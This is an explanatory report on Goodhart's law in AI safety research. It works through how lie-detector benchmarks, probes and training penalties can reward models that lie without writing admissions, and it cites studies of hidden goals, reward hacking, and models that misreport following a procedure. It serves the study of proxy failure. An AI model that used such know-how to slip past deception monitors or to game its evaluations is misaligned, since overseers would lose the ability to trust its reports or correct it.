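# Goodhart's law in AI safety research: how proxy measures come apart from the goal

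## What a proxy is and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is best known as the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Goodhart coined it in 1975 as a remark on monetary policy, and writers in the social sciences and machine learning have since adopted it. It matters to AI safety research, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, because researchers can seldom measure what they care about. For example, they may want to know whether a future AI system will deceive its operators, but have to measure some property of today's systems instead. What they want to be true is called the goal, and what they measure in its place is called the proxy.

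### A lie detector that catches only admissions

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, published an essay on research method called *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of its examples is an imaginary lie detector that is meant to score whether a language model is asserting something it believes to be false, but catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on its makers' benchmark but fail on strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone in pursuit of an aim and has no reason to say so.

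Such a detector can win a fair comparison. Suppose a benchmark holds 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and 80 of the lies come with an admission in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. This could easily happen if the benchmark's builders produced the lies by telling a model to lie, since the model may repeat the instruction in its reasoning. In real use, only 5 lies in 100 come with an admission. Detector A catches every admission and nothing else. Detector B works differently and catches 70% of lies, with or without an admission. Neither flags any honest answers.

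A common way to score detectors is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Both detectors pass every honest answer, and A catches 80% of the lies in the benchmark, so A scores (0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.90.

| | Lies caught, benchmark | Balanced accuracy, benchmark | Lies caught, in use | Balanced accuracy, in use |
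|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80 of 100 | 0.90 | 5 of 100 | 0.525 |
| Detector B | 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 70 of 100 | 0.85 |

A team that chooses by benchmark score will deploy A, which is barely better than a coin toss in use, and discard B. If *q* is the share of lies that contain an admission, A scores (1 + *q*)/2 and B always scores 0.85, so A ranks higher whenever *q* exceeds 0.70. The ranking therefore depends on how the lies were collected. A larger benchmark collected in the same way would only give the same ranking with more confidence.

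A different measure would not help either. Most real detectors give each answer a graded score, and researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, with ties counting half. Chance is again 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On the benchmark, A scores the lie higher in 80% of pairs and ties in the other 20%, so its AUROC is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, the same figure as before. The two measures are always equal for a detector that only answers yes or no.

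In practice, detector B might be a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output). A probe does not need the model to write anything incriminating, but it can still fail in the same way as A. If its training examples are mostly lies with admissions, it may learn to recognise the internal trace of an admission, and the benchmark would not reveal this to its makers.

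The two halves of the table differ because of a distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which researchers test a method and the cases on which they use it. A's score would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.525 even if there had been no other detector. Choosing between A and B by score also meant that the detector with the misleading score was the one used. Such a choice applies optimisation pressure, which is how strongly people or training processes select candidates for scoring well on the proxy. The pressure here was about as weak as it can be, because there were only two candidates.

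Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe this in general terms with a set of possible states *s*, a true goal *G*(*s*) that the decision-maker cannot act on, and a proxy *M*(*s*) that they can. In the simplest case, the decision-maker fixes a threshold *c* and keeps only the states with *M*(*s*) ≥ *c*. For the lie detectors, each state is a candidate detector, *M* is its score on the benchmark, *G* is its score in use, and any threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 keeps A and rejects B. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

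Two detectors are too few to show a correlation, so suppose there are a hundred. Across the whole group, those with better benchmark scores might well do better in use, because a very bad detector fails everywhere. But the detectors that rely most on admissions get the highest scores, and among them a better score may go with a worse result in use. Someone who checked the proxy against the goal across all hundred would find a positive correlation and still choose badly by picking a top scorer. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can make a correlation break down like this, ranging from noise in the proxy to interference by an agent with other aims.

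### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart came to the idea after one of his own equations failed. At the Bank of England he had estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and by 1970 the relation looked quite stable. The Bank used his result as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. In 1972 and 1973, lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) attributes much of this to the change of regime itself, because banks that were newly free to compete offered such high rates on deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. Critics blamed lax policy. The equation for narrow money continued to hold. Goodhart noticed that much the same had happened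 in most developed countries, and that the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the monetary total the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

He presented the observation at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", he wrote, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The memoir calls this a "jocular footnote" and gives a stronger version, which omits "tend to" and makes a government the party seeking control. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an encyclopedia-style entry written in Goodhart's first person and posted on a central-banking blog, he grants that the oil shock and the property boom of those years would have weakened the relations somewhat anyway. He also grants that he had no deeper analysis behind the remark, only "some limited empirical observation", which covered a handful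 of countries over about three years.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell described a similar problem slightly earlier, in a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that he presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats the two discoveries as independent and Campbell's as the first. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

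The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in a passage on examination performance in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

The three versions describe different failures, though people often treat them as the same claim. Goodhart describes the breakdown of a relation between two quantities, such as the money supply and national income. Strathern mentions only the measure and doesn't specify what it measures. She also treats the failure as all or nothing, while Campbell treats it as a matter of degree. Only Campbell predicts damage to the activity itself as well as the loss of a good indicator. In *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, Bloom and Nesov retell a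 Soviet story that includes both harms. A factory graded on the number of shoes it made began making large numbers of tiny ones, so the figures stopped tracking productivity and the country got worse shoes.

In the lie detector example, Goodhart's wording describes a benchmark score that no longer predicts performance in use. Strathern's describes a benchmark that no longer distinguishes good detectors from bad ones. Campbell's would also predict that a field which rewards high scores on such a benchmark will come to spend its time building detectors that are better at finding admissions. This last effect is the most serious, but the example gives no evidence for it because it doesn't include a community of researchers with career incentives.

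Some sources interpret the law more loosely. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on a site about open scholarship, defines it as the claim that measuring something inherently changes how people behave. That definition is too broad for this report, but it is also too narrow because it leaves out cases where measurement doesn't change behavior. The models in the worked example lied exactly as they would have without a benchmark, and the choice still went wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant complain that wider interpretation has made the term's meaning unclear, which is partly why they give a new definition of a Goodhart effect.

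Safety researchers mostly use a version close to Strathern's that explicitly mentions optimisation. Bloom and Nesov say that a proxy for some value will cease to be a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. Read strictly, this is false. Detector B scored 0.85 both on the benchmark and in use, so the benchmark would have served the team well if they had happened to prefer that detector. Manheim and Garrabrant are more careful and tie the importance of Goodhart effects to how much power goes into optimising the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) still call the law an adage, but they set out to formalise it, and their paper's title, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allows for a benign case.

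### Goals that nobody can check yet

Most people who use a proxy eventually find out whether it worked. Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years of his estimating it, and he could see this because new statistics on money and incomes kept arriving. Safety researchers often have no such data to check a proxy against. In the worked example, they would have only the left half of the table.

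The DeepMind team calls a project's intermediate goal its "North Star", meaning something worth achieving on the way to making artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) turn out well. The team thinks researchers can rarely study their North Star directly, because future models will differ from present ones in many ways. Researchers can instead work on a proxy task, a concrete research task on today's models whose result is meant to show progress towards the North Star. Others use "downstream task" in much the same sense, but the team prefers "proxy" because the word reminds people that the task is not their real goal.

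Google DeepMind gives lie detection as an example. The North Star is the ability to detect deception in future AI systems. A possible proxy task is to detect lies that current models tell without being set up to by researchers, for instance when someone asks a model whether it faked test results. The team is wary of this task because researchers would first have to find natural examples and establish that they are something like deception. The team thinks it is reasonable to wait for better examples before working on lie detection.

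Researchers can instead create a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour so that they can study it. In one experiment that the DeepMind team discusses, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to uncover it. Because the first group knew the goal, the colleagues' answers could be checked. But success on a model organism is a proxy for success on a real case, and a method that achieves the first may not achieve the second. The investigators in this experiment had access to training data that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which had been used to plant the goal, and some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The DeepMind team admires the work but doubts that such a search would succeed on a real case, where nobody would have planted documents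 to find.

A lie detector's failure is harder to notice than a bridge's collapse, because operators can't tell an undetected lie from an honest reply. Even after a system is in service, its operators may never learn that detector A is missing 95 lies in 100 unless they have a separate way to find out which answers were lies.

### Choosing methods and training models

Optimisation pressure on a proxy can come from researchers choosing among methods. They try several detectors, or many versions of one, and keep whichever scores best. The DeepMind essay is describing this kind of pressure when it warns that people who optimise too hard for a proxy will overfit to its quirks, meaning that they fit features of the test material that do not hold elsewhere. This can happen without dishonesty, but temptation makes it worse. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry notes that authorities like to be able to show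 that they met the targets they set, and a research team that picks its own benchmark is in a similar position. Because choosing among detectors does not change the models under study, a new set of lies collected by a different method would quickly expose detector A.

Pressure can also come from training. Suppose that a developer penalises a model every time detector A fires, and that the model begins with 100 lies, 80 of them with admissions. Training might turn 40 of those 80 into honest answers and leave the other 40 as lies without admissions. The alarms would fall from 80 to zero, but the lies would fall only from 100 to 60. The alarms would also fall to zero if all 80 remained lies and only lost their admissions, so the developer couldn't distinguish the two outcomes by counting alarms. The penalty doesn't favour honest answers over lies without admissions. Bloom and Nesov warn about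 this kind of pressure when they say that a powerful AI that optimises for a proxy of what humans care about will break the proxy down.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study a related case mathematically, in which an analyst fits a prediction formula to clean data and the people whose behaviour it predicts later alter their inputs, at a known cost to themselves, to get a better result. They show how this manipulation biases the predictions of penalised regressions, which shrink the weight on each input to guard against overfitting. For some kinds of cost, they also find a remedy, in which the analyst adjusts the training data to reflect how people would have responded to each candidate formula, then judges the formula on the adjusted data. This requires knowing the cost of manipulation. For a language model, nobody knows the cost of leaving an admission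 out of the chain of thought, and it may be close to zero.

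## Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four categories by what makes a proxy diverge from its goal. Garrabrant first proposed the categories in a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and Manheim helped him turn it into a paper. Garrabrant still wrote that there were "(at least) four" mechanisms when he announced the paper in *New paper* (2018), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

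His post illustrates them with height and basketball ability, which are correlated:

- Regressional Goodhart: choosing for a high proxy also chooses for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6′3″.
- Extremal Goodhart: choosing for a high proxy leads to cases so unusual that the old relation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
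- Causal Goodhart: acting on the proxy fails to move the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. (Here skill is the proxy and height is the goal.)
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with other aims exploits the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The categories matter because they need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, suppose a team scores many candidate lie detectors on a benchmark and deploys the one with the highest score. The proxy *M* is the benchmark score and the goal *G* is balanced accuracy in use, both in percentage points.

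### Regressional: a lucky winner

In the model for regressional Goodhart, *M* = *G* + normal(*μ*, *σ*²), the proxy *M* is the goal *G* plus normally distributed error. A detector with a very high score probably has both high quality and an error that raised its score, so its quality is predictably lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects and say nobody can avoid it with an inexact metric.

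Suppose 100 detectors have a true quality that averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The benchmark error is independent of quality, averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 3. (A benchmark of 100 lies and 100 honest answers gives an error of about this size for a detector that gets 70% of each right.) The variances add to 9 + 9 = 18, so the scores have a standard deviation of √18, or about 4.24. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 10.6 points higher than the average detector.

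How much of that lead is real depends on how much of the variance in scores comes from quality:

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The winner scores about 80.6 and is truly worth about 75.3. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives these leads over the average detector:

| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best candidate |
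|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 11.6 |

When the team chooses from 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the gap between the chosen detector's score and its quality grows from 5.3 points to 8.2, but the detector is also 2.9 points better. Garrabrant therefore advises people who face only this effect to keep choosing the candidate with the highest score. They will overestimate its quality, but no other choice would have been better on average. This holds when errors are normally distributed, but not always when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common.

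The team can detect the effect by scoring the winner again on a fresh sample of the same kind of lies. Its score should drop from about 80.6 to about 75.3. The fresh sample serves as a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. Garrabrant recommends using such a proxy and compares it to setting aside data for testing.

More data reduces the effect. If the team makes the benchmark four times as large, the standard deviation of the error halves to 1.5. The best of 100 then scores 8.4 points above average, while its true value is 6.7 above, so the gap shrinks to 1.7 points. But a larger benchmark only reduces the error that comes from having few examples. It doesn't correct any bias in how the lies were collected.

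### Extremal: the relation changes at the top

In extremal Goodhart, the error isn't random. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions.

Model insufficiency happens when the proxy relies on a simplified relation that is roughly right for ordinary cases but wrong for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as *M* = *G*(*s*) + *G*′(*s*), where the second term depends on the state *s* and grows as selection moves away from ordinary states. They compare this to fitting a simple curve to data in which the more complicated terms are too small to notice.

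Let *w* be the weight a lie detector puts on explicit admissions of lying. Suppose its benchmark score is 70 + 10*w*, but its accuracy in use is only 70 + 10*w* − 10*w*², because a detector that relies heavily on admissions misses other signs. If the team's early detectors all have *w* below 0.2, score and accuracy differ by less than 0.4 points and the benchmark looks excellent. At *w* = 0.5, the score is 75 and accuracy in use peaks at 72.5. At *w* = 1, the score is 80 but accuracy is back down to 70. Unlike in the regressional case, choosing the highest score can leave the team with a worse detector.

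A change in regime happens when the proxy tracks the goal correctly up to some value *a* but relates to it differently above *a*. The formula is *G* = *M* + *x* for *M* ≤ *a* and *G* = *M* + *y* for *M* > *a*. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

Labelling mistakes can create such a boundary in a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers labelled as lies and 100 labelled as honest, and 5 labels in each group are wrong. A detector that classifies every answer correctly then scores 95%. To score higher, a detector must match some of the wrong labels, so each percentage point above 95 lowers its highest possible true accuracy by one point. A detector that scores 100% classifies only 95% of the answers correctly.

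Garrabrant gives a more abstract example in which the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a large disc are possible. Someone who samples a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will tend to get a good value for the goal too. With enough samples, they will end up at the edge of the disc where the proxy is highest and the goal is zero. Without the disc, only regressional Goodhart would remain.

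A correlation across the whole group won't reveal this, so the team needs data on the highest scorers. It could test the top ten on lies collected by another method and check whether their ranking stays the same.

To reduce the effect, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it belongs to a very different domain. One way is quantilisation, or picking at random from the top fraction of options. If the errors are only regressional, quantilisation does worse than picking the top scorer. In the example with 100 detectors, a random choice from the top ten has an expected true lead of about 3.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the top scorer. A team therefore can't tell whether quantilisation will help unless it knows which effect it faces.

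### Causal: raising the score without raising quality

Choosing a detector by its score doesn't change the detector. Garrabrant uses a nearly identical case, choosing an algorithm by its performance on test inputs, as an example where causal Goodhart can't occur. Causal Goodhart becomes possible once the team starts changing things to get better scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways such an intervention can break the relation between the score and the goal.

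The team might intervene on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Suppose careful cleaning of training data improves both benchmark scores and accuracy in use. If the team makes every developer use the same thorough cleaning process, all the detectors get better. But the scores become a weaker guide to which detector is best, because they no longer reflect differences in how carefully developers cleaned their data. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which pupils' results on two different tests are less correlated. The intervention may be worthwhile, but selecting detectors by score achieves less afterwards.

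The team might instead intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the path from goal to proxy. A good detector flags the lies in the benchmark, and the flags determine its score. If the team adds a rule that flags those answers, even a poor detector gets a perfect score for catching lies.

In metric manipulation, the crudest form, the team changes the score itself, for example by entering a better figure in the results table. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes grades.

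None of these requires a false belief about how the system works. In another of the paper's examples, a planner uses a correct wind model to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim instead calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". The windmill case fits both descriptions if the planner understood the wind but forgot the effect of the windmills.

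An experiment can reveal a causal failure. The team could apply a change to a random half of its detectors and compare the two halves on the benchmark and on lies from real use. If only the benchmark scores differ, the change isn't affecting the goal, which is catching real lies. The talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues similarly that a surrogate's correlation with the target doesn't show whether improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimization pressure increases.

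Garrabrant and Manheim disagree about how serious this category is. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he couldn't think of a good AI example and that such errors were easy to avoid. Manheim considers it harder to deal with than the regressional and extremal kinds, which he thinks caution can largely prevent. He argues that even randomised trials don't establish causal structure unless they cover every combination of factors, and ten yes-or-no design choices give 1,024 combinations. He also expects causal failures to appear mainly after deployment, because designers restrict what a system can do in tests. In the comments he defended a stronger claim, that inferring causal structure is computationally intractable in general, but conceded that computational complexity wasn't his field.

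The earlier example of training against detector A suggests that Manheim could be right here. Lying can lead to admissions, which set off the alarm, so a penalty that removes only the admissions intervenes on an intermediary. Developers could easily do this by accident.

### Adversarial: someone else has a stake in the score

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal causes the proxy to stop tracking the decision-maker's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this into misalignment, where the agent acts on its own initiative, and cobra effects, where the decision-maker has given the agent an incentive.

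Their model of misalignment, which they link to Campbell's law, uses two metrics. The decision-maker selects on *M*ᴿ = *G*ᴿ + *X*, where *X* is a part of the score unrelated to the goal. The agent knows this and selects beforehand on *M*ᴬ = *G*ᴬ · *X*, its own goal multiplied by the same *X*.

Suppose, for example, that a company supplies the detectors and wants the team to deploy one that misses the lies of the company's own model. Let *G*ᴬ be +1 for a detector that misses those lies and −1 for one that catches them. Let *X* be +1 if the benchmark scores the detector too high and −1 if it scores it too low. All four combinations are equally common. The company submits only detectors for which the product of *G*ᴬ and *X* is +1, so every overrated detector it submits misses its model's lies, and every underrated one catches them. The team then picks a high scorer, which is probably overrated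 and therefore misses those lies. If the company had submitted every detector, only half of the overrated ones would have missed them.

Across all the detectors, the company's metric is uncorrelated with its goal, and a correlation appears only among those the team selects. The company is relying on the team's selection to do its work. (Manheim and Garrabrant let *X* have any mean, but the zero correlation requires a mean of zero.)

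Cobra effects take their name from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras. In the model, the incentive adds the decision-maker's metric to the agent's goal, which becomes *G*ᴬ + *M*ᴿ. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the decision-maker ignored because it had always been constant or nobody had observed it. If the team offered a prize for the highest score on a public benchmark, a contestant might train a detector on the test answers, which nobody had done when the team first checked that scores predicted accuracy in use.

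A contestant can also do harm without any such trick. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a non-causal cobra effect. Suppose 100 contestants each try 100 variants on the public benchmark and submit the best. The team sees 100 entries and expects the winner's score to be about 5.3 points too high. But the winner is the best of 10,000 detectors, so the team should expect its score to be 8.2 points too high.

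A second benchmark that no contestant has seen would reveal both kinds of gaming. The main way to reduce them is to hide the measure from the agent. Garrabrant gives the example of an employer who doesn't tell staff which metrics count. He doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent AI, and it already protects less against a model that can recognise a test. His only other suggestion is to pick a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything, but he calls this "not a good plan".

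### Cases on the border

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the categories "often occur together". A public contest for lie detectors could easily produce all four kinds of failure at once. Even a single failure can be hard to assign to one category.

Suppose that researchers collect lies by telling models to play a liar, and that one detector scores well because it reacts to the wording of role-play. The researchers' instructions cause both the wording and the lies. Even with this shared cause, whether the failure is causal depends on what the team did. Manheim and Garrabrant say that someone who overlooks a shared cause and merely selects on the proxy gets a regressional or extremal effect. If the team just picked this detector for its score, the failure is extremal, because the team has selected from an unusual group of detectors for which the score means something else. The failure would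 be causal if the team had noticed that role-play features go with high scores and built them into its other detectors.

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart gives the same answer. He asks whether the problem would disappear if people had found a case with a high proxy value rather than created one. A detector that the team had merely found would fail just as badly on lies without role-play, so the failure isn't causal.

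There may also be no Goodhart effect. If the team had only one detector and never chose it for its score, its drop in performance during use comes from an ordinary distribution shift. But training the detector could also count as optimisation against the labels, which would make the failure extremal again. Either way, the team can check for the problem by rewriting the lies without the role-play wording and seeing whether the detector still catches them.

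By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with aims, but similar failures occur without anyone trying to cause them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the taxonomy to systems with several agents, none of which needs to be malicious. One of its failure modes is accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system past a threshold that none would have reached alone. For example, fishing fleets in different regions may each take a modest catch and jointly cause the fish population to collapse. Manheim also mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

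*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) treats proxy failure as a risk in any goal-oriented system, with parallels in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology. Its abstract begins by leaving open whether these cases share a mechanism or are only superficially similar. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarising the alignment literature, treats the gap between proxy and goal as a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimiser's intent.

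A model's aims matter to the choice of remedy, even when the alarm count looks the same. If a model deliberately stops writing admissions because it knows about the detector and wants to avoid it, keeping the detector secret may help. If training has removed the admissions because the developer penalised alarms, secrecy won't help, since the penalty changes the model whether or not it knows that a detector exists. The developer would have to stop training on the alarms.

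### Objections and later versions

The most direct criticism comes from a forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law. If taller players are still better on average, height hasn't stopped being a good measure. It was always imperfect, and it is no worse among the tallest players. The critic would prefer to reserve the term for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect correlation.

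The 100 detectors support this, with one qualification. An extra point of score still predicts half a point of quality at every level, but the correlation falls from 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.38 in the top tenth because the top scorers differ less from one another. The critic mentions this narrowing but considers it irrelevant. Since the slope stays the same, the relation has hardly collapsed, and the regressional case barely meets Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect. The category is still useful because a team that ignores it will promise 80.6 and deliver 75.3.

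The same critic finds the adversarial category too broad and notes that it is defined by agents, while the others are mostly statistical. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the categories cover every case without overlapping. The critic later accepted that this mixture is probably the best anyone can do. Manheim replied that the paper had acknowledged that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He added that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

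Mateusz's post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead classifies failures by the decision-maker's mistake about a causal diagram. The decision-maker can be wrong about which variables affect which, the mathematical form of those effects, or the distribution of the random components. The mistake can arise because the decision-maker learned the wrong thing, because the world changed, or because the decision-maker's own action changed it. Causal Goodhart is then an error about which variables affect which, and extremal Goodhart is an error about mathematical form. Adversarial Goodhart is one way for the world to change between learning and acting, so agents don't need a separate category. But this classification leaves out that the change was aimed at the decision-maker, which is the reason for hiding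 a measure.

Researchers also use the original labels loosely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) examines cases where an AI system's output includes a commitment to follow a procedure, but the system doesn't follow it. For example, a model may read all the files in one batch after generating a commitment to read each one individually. Nine human raters couldn't reliably distinguish individual from batch reading using the text alone. The paper calls this failure regressional, but describes it as a correlation that breaks at the optimum for structural reasons. The proxy omits a factor that affects the goal, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms the failure is regressional only if that factor behaves like random noise. If optimisation systematically favours batch reading, the failure is extremal, and collecting more ratings of the same text won't fix it.

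*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses Campbell's name in yet another sense. In its "Goodhart regime", the evaluation is fixed and an agent shifts effort from what the evaluation misses to what it covers. In its "Campbell regime", the agent also makes its outputs harder to assess, so the evaluation covers less than before. Better evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime but may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime, if a capable agent can degrade the evaluation faster than people can improve it. The paper presents this as an unproven conjecture.

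Manheim later regrouped the failures of metrics by their practical causes: unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations that creates perverse incentives, and confusion about the goal. The 2018 taxonomy has no category for the last of these because it assumes that a definite *G* exists. That assumption may not hold for lie detection. If researchers disagree about when a language model believes something, they also disagree about which of its answers are lies, so they cannot compare *M* with *G*.

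## When more optimisation stops helping and when it does harm

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the effect "weak Goodhart" when optimising a proxy further is useless for the goal and "strong Goodhart" when it is harmful. They prove, for several families of distributions, that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

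### How large errors decide the outcome

Their model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, is the same as the earlier one for regressional Goodhart, except that the error *ξ* need not be normally distributed. They first assume that the error is independent of the goal. Optimising means keeping only the top fraction *α* of candidates by score, and *ρ*ₐ is the correlation between score and goal within that group. In weak Goodhart *ρ*ₐ is near zero, and in strong Goodhart it is negative.

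The effect of stricter selection depends on the tail of the error's distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same high score. If the errors are normally distributed, large ones become rare so fast that the good candidate's advantage grows as the threshold rises, and stricter selection keeps improving the group. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, so the advantage stays constant. If the goal also has a maximum, the average quality of the selected group levels off, which is called weak Goodhart.

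Power-law errors are worse. Suppose the goal *G* lies between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*⁴. At a threshold of 4, a candidate with *G* = 1 is about three times as likely to pass as one with *G* = 0, because (4/3)⁴ is about 3.2. At a threshold of 100, it is only 4% more likely to pass. Raising the threshold therefore undoes the benefit of the earlier selection, and the average *G* falls back towards its value among unselected candidates. Among candidates that pass, *G* and the proxy score are negatively correlated. At a threshold of 4, those with *G* = 0 exceed the threshold by 1.33 points on average, and those with *G* = 1 by only 1 point.

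The earlier example of choosing among lie detectors can show the same reversal if the score has no ceiling. Suppose one detector in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program that adds hundreds or thousands of points, regardless of the detector's quality. Once the pool contains a faulty score, the detector with the most added points is chosen, and its expected quality is only average.

| Candidates | Winner's true lead, normal errors only | Winner's true lead, with rare faults |
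|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.0 |

A team that tested the proxy on 100 detectors would have a 90% chance of seeing no fault. In that case, it would measure roughly the same correlation as before, about 0.71, and have no warning of what happens with 10,000 detectors.

Even a correctly measured correlation between proxy and goal doesn't determine when more optimisation stops helping, because the limit also depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write *ε* for the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, so *ε* = √(1/*ρ*² − 1) for an overall correlation *ρ*. Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is not to select a smaller fraction of candidates than about *ε*. For normal errors, their rough limit is exp(−1/(2*ε*²)).

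| Overall correlation | *ε* | Smallest fraction, heavy-tailed error | Smallest fraction, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | about 48% (the paper prints 49%) | about 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | about 14% | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The heavy-tailed rule requires a correlation of 0.99995 between the proxy and the goal if a team wants to keep only the top 1%, and hardly any proxy in safety research could reach that.

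The two limits don't mark the same event. Below the heavy-tailed limit, selection may start to lower the goal. Below the normal limit, the score only becomes less informative about differences within the selected group, and it does so gradually: at the fractions in the table, the correlation inside the group is still about 0.66 and 0.71. The goal itself keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign Goodhart. (They also reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so a goal that merely sinks back to its unselected average is strong Goodhart in the 2024 paper and weak in theirs.)

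The percentages in the heavy-tailed rule are rough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the rule for a very small *ε* and a goal that has a maximum, and they leave out constant factors that depend on the power law's exponent. When the goal also has a power-law tail, harm can start much later. In one of their examples *ε* is 1/256, but strong Goodhart appears only when selection keeps about one candidate in 4 million. If the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, the correlation between proxy and goal among top candidates approaches 1, because an extreme score usually comes from an extremely good candidate.

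El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the designers' estimate of user satisfaction has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest estimate has a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting reaches 56,539. They don't treat this as evidence about real systems.

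### When errors depend on the goal

Treating a benchmark's errors as independent of a lie detector's quality is a strong assumption. The errors may well be larger for bad detectors than for good ones, since a bad detector has more ways to score higher than its quality warrants.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the score's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Selecting for high scores then drives the expected goal to minus infinity, because the highest scores come from where extreme errors are most common, which here is among the worst candidates. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

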